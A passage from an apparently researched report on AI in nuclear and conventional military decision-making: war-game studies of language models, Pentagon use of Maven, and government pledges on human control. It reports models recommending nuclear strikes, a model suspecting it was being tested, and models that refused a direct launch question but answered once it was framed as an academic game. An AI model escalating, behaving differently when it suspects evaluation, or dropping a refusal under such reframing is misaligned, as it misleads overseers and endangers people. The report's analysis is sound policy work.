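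In some prompts, they also mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that alarming language alone has a modest effect on that model, although Payne's prompts were much stronger.

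*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game that made launching as attractive as possible. A model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last turn, when a launch guaranteed victory and the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every version, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

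Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily, and its choice depended on language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then added an instruction to write out all analysis in a given language. With the same English prompt, Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which were not in the prompt.

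GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so the effect of the set-up is easy to see.

| Set-up | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one question, five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne: game without a deadline | 450 or higher in 17% of appearances |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 450 or higher in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent: last turn, no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

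The rows measure slightly different things, and a long game gives a model more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does. But the results differ so much that no single figure can describe how readily GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons.

Newer models also respond strongly to prompts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland played by eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and a prompt that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in the game meant moves such as economic pressure, military posturing or leaving an alliance. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, presents simulations of a conflict over Taiwan in 2030 that drew on exercises with human players. It argues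 that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

### Critics and replies

Payne's results led to headlines about bloodthirsty machines. Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in war games, thought these headlines missed the point. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, they argue that war games exist to study human judgment under pressure, so a game between language models produces data only about language models. They praise Payne's design and accept that it can teach something about what he calls "machine psychology", but not that it shows how a crisis between human leaders would go.

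They also think the escalation was predictable from the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that the training data doesn't cover. This explanation is plausible, and Touchent's Japanese results fit it, but outsiders can't check it because companies don't disclose their training data.

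Panda and Reddie misread Payne on one point. They say he hypothesizes that models escalate because of a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained and that the deadline overcame its restraint.

The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation for much of the escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, and the gravest threats count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence within each game that escalating worked. Conceding usually lost territory, so models that played to win had little reason to do it.

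Payne anticipates a related objection, that his Cold War setting primed the models to act out Cold War stories. He replies that some historical context is useful, that every model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts. Those differences show that the prompts did not fully determine the results, but the prompts and scoring could still have pushed all three models towards escalation by different amounts.

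Payne also writes that the models lacked the horror that has restrained human leaders since 1945. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* points out that no people played his game. He therefore can't show that people would have been more careful. Most of Weiner and Kütt's participants also picked an escalatory option when they had 15 minutes to answer an attack.

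Models may also act differently when they detect a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Claude model had considered that it might be in a test. This could distort war game results in either direction, since a model may be more cautious than in real use if it suspects a safety test, or may play to win if it thinks the crisis is a game. Touchent found that several of nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the prompt described the decision as a move in an academic game.

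### Advice, planning and training

No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne doesn't claim that any will. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that strategists already use models for advice, and that this shapes their discussions. He concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may behave very differently in another, so developers should test models with and without time pressure. That advice is sound even if the deadline explains only part of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

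Time pressure could also make unstable advice harder to notice. The nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, said that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short. Staff with an hour can ask a model the same question five times and check whether the answers conflict, but with three minutes they would probably ask once. On about a quarter of the escalation prompts in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, whether that one answer recommended a nuclear option would depend on chance. In experiments by Weiner and by Slovic and colleagues, the options on a list affected what people chose, so a nuclear threat that appears by chance could influence a leader.

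In planning and training, a strange answer is less dangerous because people have time to question it. Panda and Reddie would use models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses and sort the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. Some organisations have gone further and let a model play the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game from November 2025 in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-powered adversary. A model can play that part cheaply and at any hour. But officers who practise against a model that never makes concessions, like those in Payne's games, may come to expect the same from a real opponent.

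## How armed forces use AI now

Military software already uses language models like those in Payne's tournament. The United States used Anthropic's Claude in its 2026 war against Iran, according to press reports cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A Pentagon official also told a federal court that a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, had helped with the strikes, Common Dreams reported. Both models supported conventional attacks. It is much harder to find out whether nuclear command posts use anything similar, because governments keep those systems secret and mostly offer only general promises about them.

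Public evidence is thin for nuclear command and early warning, fairly good for software that helps staff choose conventional targets, and patchy for autonomous weapons.

### American nuclear command

In March 2025 General Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Hays (2026) quotes the statement in *On the Precipice* as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in nuclear command.

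Fausto fears the faster decisions that Cotton named as a goal. But Cotton did not say in the statement whether the president would get the time that staff save.

The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Both versions mention informing the president as well as carrying out the order, so they appear to cover early warning. Neither specifies how much time the human must have, or whether that person must see the sensor data rather than only the software's conclusion.

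Other officers have been less strict. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers described AI that would speed up decisions, deliver orders quickly and securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance. They wanted humans in the loop "or at least on" it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it, but only in the time the system takes to act. The officers ruled out letting a machine decide alone to use nuclear weapons.

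The most specific public account of the AI that the United States has installed in nuclear command is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists, some from government. The participants said that AI was already in use in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing. They largely meant "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote, for example to merge warning data from several command centres. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data, but could not tell whether it was considering language models.

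The AI "already in" American early warning is much older than a reader might assume. The participants also thought much of the system was too old to run modern AI. They knew of no official guidance for judging proposals to add AI, or for comparing it with other ways of gaining decision time. Some worried, as Fausto does, that AI meant to give the president more time to decide would shorten that time by encouraging quicker decisions.

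Little seems to have changed by mid-2026. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only nuclear use they named was cybersecurity for command systems. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that in August Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon was integrating as it modernised its nuclear forces.

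Some supporters would limit AI to an advisory role. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent answers on roughly this task.

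Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, sees much faster change. He told reporters in October 2026 that AI was taking on military tasks at the expense of human judgment, including in the nuclear domain, according to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Public evidence supports him on conventional targeting, but for American nuclear forces it points to old software, a few newer tools in peripheral roles, and many plans.

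### Perimeter and the other arsenals

Russia's Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the closest known thing to an automatic nuclear system. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on the account of an officer who had worked on it. Soviet leaders first had to activate the system in a crisis. If communications with them then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below.

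Russia's Perimeter system is semi-automatic because its crew takes the last step. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said it was still in service. No public evidence shows that Russia has added modern AI to it, and its current design is secret.

Perimeter was partly meant to give leaders more time, although people often cite it as a frightening example of machine control. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This benefit depends on the sensors and the crew working properly in a real nuclear crisis, which nobody can fully test.

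China's warning system is newer. In its annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert would reach a command centre within three or four minutes. If this is right, the warning takes up little of the missile's half-hour flight, and AI could shorten it by only a minute or two. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and Chinese early warning. The China specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop had little public information to work with. They said that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing AI in nuclear command, so either could react to a system that does not exist.

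Britain and France rely on submarines at sea, which reduces the pressure to launch on warning. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, but it does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry it out. India, Pakistan and Israel publish almost nothing. For the nuclear-armed states as a group, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls AI's role in national security "still-nascent" and stresses how much remains unknown.

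### Maven and the pace of strikes

The Pentagon is far more open about the Maven Smart System, its main decision-support software for conventional war. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to search drone video for targets. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

Maven now puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. It draws a yellow box around anything its models identify as a possible target. A user can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, and order the strike in the same program. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. CSIS infers a figure of about 80,000 users in 2026 from Palantir's claims about growth.

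In exercises held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Figures on pace come from the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the total for the first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave the four-day total in a sworn statement, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count for the longest of the three periods.

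| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 500 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons must use different measures, because American forces managed about half the scale in 2003 without Maven. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and target lists drawn up before the war, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how many of the 13,000 strikes Maven made possible.

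Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations, said that threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These faster warnings are the best wartime example for those who say AI gives people time, since a pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes sooner has that much longer to avoid it.

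### More strikes or more thought

Armed forces seem to have used most of the time saved in targeting to carry out more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Klare says the software reads damage reports after an attack and produces a new target list within minutes.

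Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 in a day. Anonymous sources have described targets being approved in 20 seconds, but Israel's armed forces say that analysts check every target.

The Pentagon has not published how long its officers spend on each target. As a rough calculation, if 20 people with Maven each worked 12 hours on the 340 targets of an average day, each target would get 42 minutes of staff time. On a day with 1,000 targets, each would get 14 minutes. A cell of 2,000 people would have had about 70 hours per target at the average pace, but by Cukor's figure they would have spent only 3 percent of that, about two hours, on analysis. Even if Maven did all the gathering, a cell that had shrunk as much as the one in the exercises would have about a third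 as much time to analyze each target. Central Command surely had more than 20 people working on targets in the Iran war, so its actual time per target may be much longer.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But it gives figures only for output and staffing, with no error rate.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what can go wrong. It killed 157 people on the first day of the war, according to a UN mission; other counts are higher. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. By September, Bloomberg had learned of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry that blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts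 and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a person made the final decision. If so, Minab fits Fausto's other warning, that AI systems carry bad information directly into military responses, better than his warning about time. But time pressure probably contributed, since the staff were handling 1,000 targets that day and an analyst with an hour to spare might have looked for a recent photograph.

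Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This makes sense because software can compare thousands of old map entries with new images faster than people can. Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) that he hopes for something similar, with people and machines catching each other's mistakes. Joseph Votel, another former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his staff often had to leave intelligence unread because it had too few analysts.

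There is little proof yet that AI makes strikes safer. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examines early American use of Maven in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after American forces began using AI there, and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. Maven did not necessarily cause the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

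The lesson for nuclear decisions is limited. Commanders in an air campaign always have another target, so they can use any time they save to carry out more strikes. A president who receives a missile warning has only one decision to make and can use the extra time only for that. But the habit of treating speed as success could carry over, especially if officers who learned it with Maven later work in nuclear command.

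### Autonomous weapons and Boldrini's claim

Karim reports that Boldrini told the Nuclear Ban Forum a machine can't tell a civilian from a combatant, or an adult from a child. Boldrini was talking about autonomous weapons, not systems like Maven, in which a person orders each strike.

Simple weapons of this kind have long existed. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, gave Task & Purpose the example of the landmine, which can't tell friend from foe. Newer ones are harder to document. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can follow a target chosen by a pilot on their own for the last stretch of a flight, even if the radio link is jammed. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were developing weapons that would fire automatically when a sensor detected movement, but he didn't name any.

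American commanders insist that people will keep deciding when to strike, but the Pentagon has resisted limits set by its suppliers. According to CSIS, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and in mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using AI for these purposes, though it is weaker evidence of military use than a fully autonomous weapon already in service would be.

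Boldrini's claim is too strong as a statement about image recognition. Software can count the people in a picture and often estimate their ages. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that a leading program's age estimates from visa photographs were off by about three years on average. That error matters little when telling a child of six from a man of thirty, but it makes a boy of seventeen impossible to classify as a child or an adult. Results would be far worse from a drone at night, looking down at someone in a hat. She would have been right to say that machines can't do this reliably in war.

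Her claim about civilians and combatants is much stronger, because the law of war does not define them by how they look. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. A camera can detect a rifle, but the man holding it may be a fighter, a shopkeeper guarding his stock or a soldier about to surrender. Age isn't a reliable guide either, because some armed groups use children as fighters. The attacker has to judge what the person is doing and why, which may depend on what happened an hour earlier and out of sight.

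People get this wrong too, so machines should be compared with soldiers who have the same information and the same few seconds. Unmanned weapons have one advantage, which is that an army can program them to hold their fire even if they may be destroyed. The Patriot crew of 2003 fired because they thought a missile was coming for them. But someone still has to write a rule for what the weapon must detect before it fires, and nobody has turned "taking a direct part in the fighting" into such a rule. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which the Red Cross's law blog published four days after the forum, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

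None of this directly affects how long a president has to decide. But a nuclear-armed state's autonomous weapons could start a fight that its leaders had not chosen and leave them to manage the resulting crisis.

### From conventional war to nuclear weapons

Conventional AI could affect nuclear decisions even if no government installs it in a nuclear command post.

| Route | What is documented | What is missing |
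|---|---|---|
| Shared sensors | US plans to feed more kinds of sensor into missile warning | A known error caused by AI |
| Shared networks | Plans to link nuclear and conventional command | Proof that targeting software feeds nuclear warning |
| Strikes on command sites | Attacks on radars, bombers and command posts | Proof that AI made them more dangerous |

The infrared satellites that watch for an attack on the United States also detect short-range missiles in regional wars. In his written answers before confirmation, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to missile warning because data from more sources would make it more accurate. He may well be right, but someone has to sort the extra data, and AI is the obvious tool. If the same model also labels objects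 for conventional forces, a mistake it learned in that work could reach the warning staff. This is technically plausible, but there is no public case of it.

Conventional and nuclear networks are likely to overlap more. The Pentagon wants to connect sensors and commanders across all its services through a project called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. CSIS describes Maven as a core part of that project, and Hays writes that nuclear command modernisation has to align with it. These plans would put Maven and nuclear command on the same network, but the project is behind. Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that, because nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, AI tools could come to serve unintended purposes as their use becomes routine.

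The evidence is best for strikes on command sites and nuclear forces, because such strikes have happened. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers at several bases in June 2025. Ukraine's security service said some drones in the second attack could switch to AI guidance if they lost their signal. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. India's strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025 also ended without nuclear use, though AI played only a small part in it.

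AI might increase the number of strikes. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control sites among the targets hit in Iran, which is over 50 a day. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a campaign at that pace against Russia or China would probably hit some sites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, even if unintentionally. The other side's leaders would then have to guess whether a nuclear attack was next. In Russia, the loss of communications would also meet one of the conditions Hoffman describes for Perimeter, although its crew would still need evidence of nuclear explosions before they could act.

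## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much of the process they cover. A pledge that covers only the launch decision does little to address Fausto's concern, because a president with sole authority to order a launch may still depend on an alarm raised by software.

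### The national pledges

The Arms Control Association keeps a list of these statements, last reviewed in July 2026. The table sorts them by what they cover.

| State | Main statements | Launch decision | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022; report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy and joint paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
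| France | Joint paper, 2022, cited again in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution; endorsement of a 2024 summit text | Yes | Only in the summit text |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Implied | Unclear |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, 2024; white paper, 2025 | Yes | No |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026 | Yes | No |
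| Israel, North Korea | None listed | – | – |

The broadest wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the NPT conference. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Informing a decision includes early warning, intelligence and the briefing. The *Blueprint for Action* from a September 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI used the same words. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the blueprint, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

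American officials have worded the promise of human control in several ways. In November 2024, President Biden joined China in affirming human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress, in its defence law for 2025, referred to "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which covers carrying out an order but not the information behind it. In 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broad version, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but it omitted the 2022 promise's words "all actions critical to". The 2022 promise therefore applied to every critical action, while under the new wording one person somewhere in the chain might be enough, even though "in all cases" sounds stricter. Officials may not have intended any change.

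The United States also had trouble getting other countries to adopt the broad wording. It put the nuclear pledge into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 and removed it before opening the declaration for endorsement that November. Su and colleagues attribute the removal to consultations with allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

China's white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The wording covers weapons, not sensors, and reads more as a principle for every state than as a description of China's own procedures. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". He did not mention warning or advice.

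Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial translation. That field could include early warning. But people can play a decisive role without approving each step, so the phrase would fit even the semi-automatic Perimeter system. In December 2024 Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. This is accurate, though the argument is also convenient for a government that dislikes binding rules.

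Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would decide to use them would end that ambiguity. North Korea's 2022 law on an "automatic" strike suggests that it is unlikely to promise human control.

The 2022 joint paper also contains a rarely quoted passage that addresses Fausto's worry more directly than any promise about human control. As Su and colleagues point out, the three governments endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The passage does not mention AI or define "sufficient". When the governments restated their policy at the UN in October 2025, they repeated the sentence about human control but left out the one about time.

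### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly addressed the subject on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as its authors, and ten more states as additional sponsors. All six authors are parties to the ban treaty. Fausto was therefore restating a concern that his government had helped put before the assembly a year earlier.

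In the preamble, the assembly worries that AI-driven decision-making in nuclear command could reduce human control, making distorted decisions and "shortened action and response windows" more likely, particularly during a launch decision. The preamble explains no more than Fausto did how faster software would leave a leader with less time. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) also leave this step unexplained when they write, in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, that AI's rapid output reduces the window for response. A second paragraph of the preamble covers technical flaws such as malfunctions, bias and false outputs.

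None of the four numbered paragraphs after the preamble mentions time. In the first, the assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. This covers the whole chain from sensor to order, so it goes further than the Chinese and Indian pledges. Despite the word "demands", the text is not binding, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

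In the second paragraph, the assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control and stating that AI systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to tell other states how they do this, "without prejudice to national security", a condition that lets a government withhold almost anything. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five that the treaty recognises, so the other four nuclear-armed states could argue that neither request applies to them.

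Governments have done more to affirm the principle of human control than to put it into practice. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states about implementing the principle.

In the third paragraph, the assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. In the fourth, it put the subject on the agenda of the 2026 session, which let states discuss it again without committing them to a new resolution.

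### Who voted against it, and why

The assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Two paragraphs went to separate votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The paragraph on technical flaws passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the one about the 2026 agenda passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The assembly held no separate vote on the paragraph about shortened decision time, and the nuclear-armed states that asked for votes on this text (the United States, Britain, France and Russia) evidently saw no need for one.

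France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three, they objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control, the resolution's main demand, which they said they already met.

They had a point about the wording, which mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has dismantled its weapons. It leaves out claims that AI could detect launches more reliably or give a president more time. China gave similar reasons for abstaining, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems, ignoring other risks, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose. Russia thought the nuclear-armed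 states should discuss the matter among themselves before the assembly did.

Russia's position would be easier to accept if those states were holding such talks. They aren't, so waiting for them means nobody discusses the subject in a forum that could produce a commitment.

In the same statement, France, Britain and the United States also responded to a different resolution from that year, which described extended deterrence, the promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, as "hastening nuclear decision-making". They said this "does not reflect reality". They have not said publicly whether they think AI could shorten decision time.

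The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had voted for a similar text in 2024, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The resolution passed by 167 to 5, and the United Nations lists Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents. The American vote on nuclear command therefore probably reflected hostility to UN rules on AI as well as the stated complaint about benefits, and it is poor evidence that Washington wants machines to make nuclear decisions.

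### Talks in 2026

Fourteen states without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, set out proposals for the April and May 2026 NPT Review Conference in the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025). They wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control over nuclear use, to report regularly on how they were reducing risks from new technology, and not to interfere with one another's command systems. The United States, Russia and France each mentioned human control in their national reports.

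The conference nevertheless failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association wrote afterwards. The immediate reason is that review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and this one reached none, so it could not have issued an agreed commitment on AI. The UN vote five months earlier suggests that agreement on AI would have been difficult anyway, since four of the five states whose promise mattered most had opposed a non-binding text on it.

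In June, governments met in Geneva for a less formal three-day exchange, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. It was the first meeting under UN auspices devoted to military AI, and the broader 2025 resolution had called for it. The United States did not attend. Many participants said that military AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed human judgment, which raises the risk of unintended escalation. They mostly discussed conventional war and systems like Maven, where the figures on pace best support their claim, but some also warned about nuclear command.

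Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to prepare ideas for the General Assembly.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on much longer and got slightly further. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed negotiating rules. At a week-long conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as reported in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).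 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

The conference belongs to a convention on conventional weapons, and any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and in 2025 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. Supporters of rules for nuclear AI face the same choice between a forum where they can win a vote and one where decisions need the consent of the states they want to bind. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not regulate nuclear warning systems.

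### What a person in the loop can't guarantee

Suppose a president has two minutes to decide, sees a single summary that software wrote from the radar and satellite data, and personally gives the order to launch. This would satisfy the Chinese and Indian pledges, and probably the American, British and French pledge too, provided that an officer had approved the summary before it reached the president.

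A government that keeps these pledges still can't build the automated launch system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, and a software fault couldn't fire its missiles without a person's agreement. But Su and colleagues argue that governments should go beyond "human in the loop", work out how much human control each task needs, and limit which kinds of AI nuclear systems may use and how extensively. Given the problem Fausto described, a useful limit would be that no leader has to act on an assessment before someone has had time to check the underlying data.

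Such a limit is hard to keep when a missile's flight time determines how long leaders have to decide. Several proposals that predate modern AI aim to give leaders more time or more reliable warnings, and they would help whether an alarm came from a language model or a faulty chip.

### Ending launch on warning

Giving up plans to launch on warning would help most, because it would remove the deadline. A government can do this alone, without dismantling any warheads. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of prompt launch in its plans, but kept the option.

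Chambers and colleagues object that the option helps deter a disarming attack. How much that matters depends on how many warheads an enemy could destroy in the silos. The United States has about 400 silo-based missiles, most with a single warhead. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each would use 800 to destroy roughly 400, and American submarines could still retaliate. Some of Russia's heavy missiles can carry ten warheads, so two attacking warheads might destroy ten. Russia has more to lose by waiting than the United States, and its leaders also have less warning.

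The objection depends on the enemy believing the promise. Outsiders can't verify a change in launch plans, and a president could reverse it during a crisis, so an attacker would still risk hitting empty silos. That risk preserves some deterrence, but the same uncertainty means the rival would gain little reassurance, and the main benefit would go to the country that made the change.

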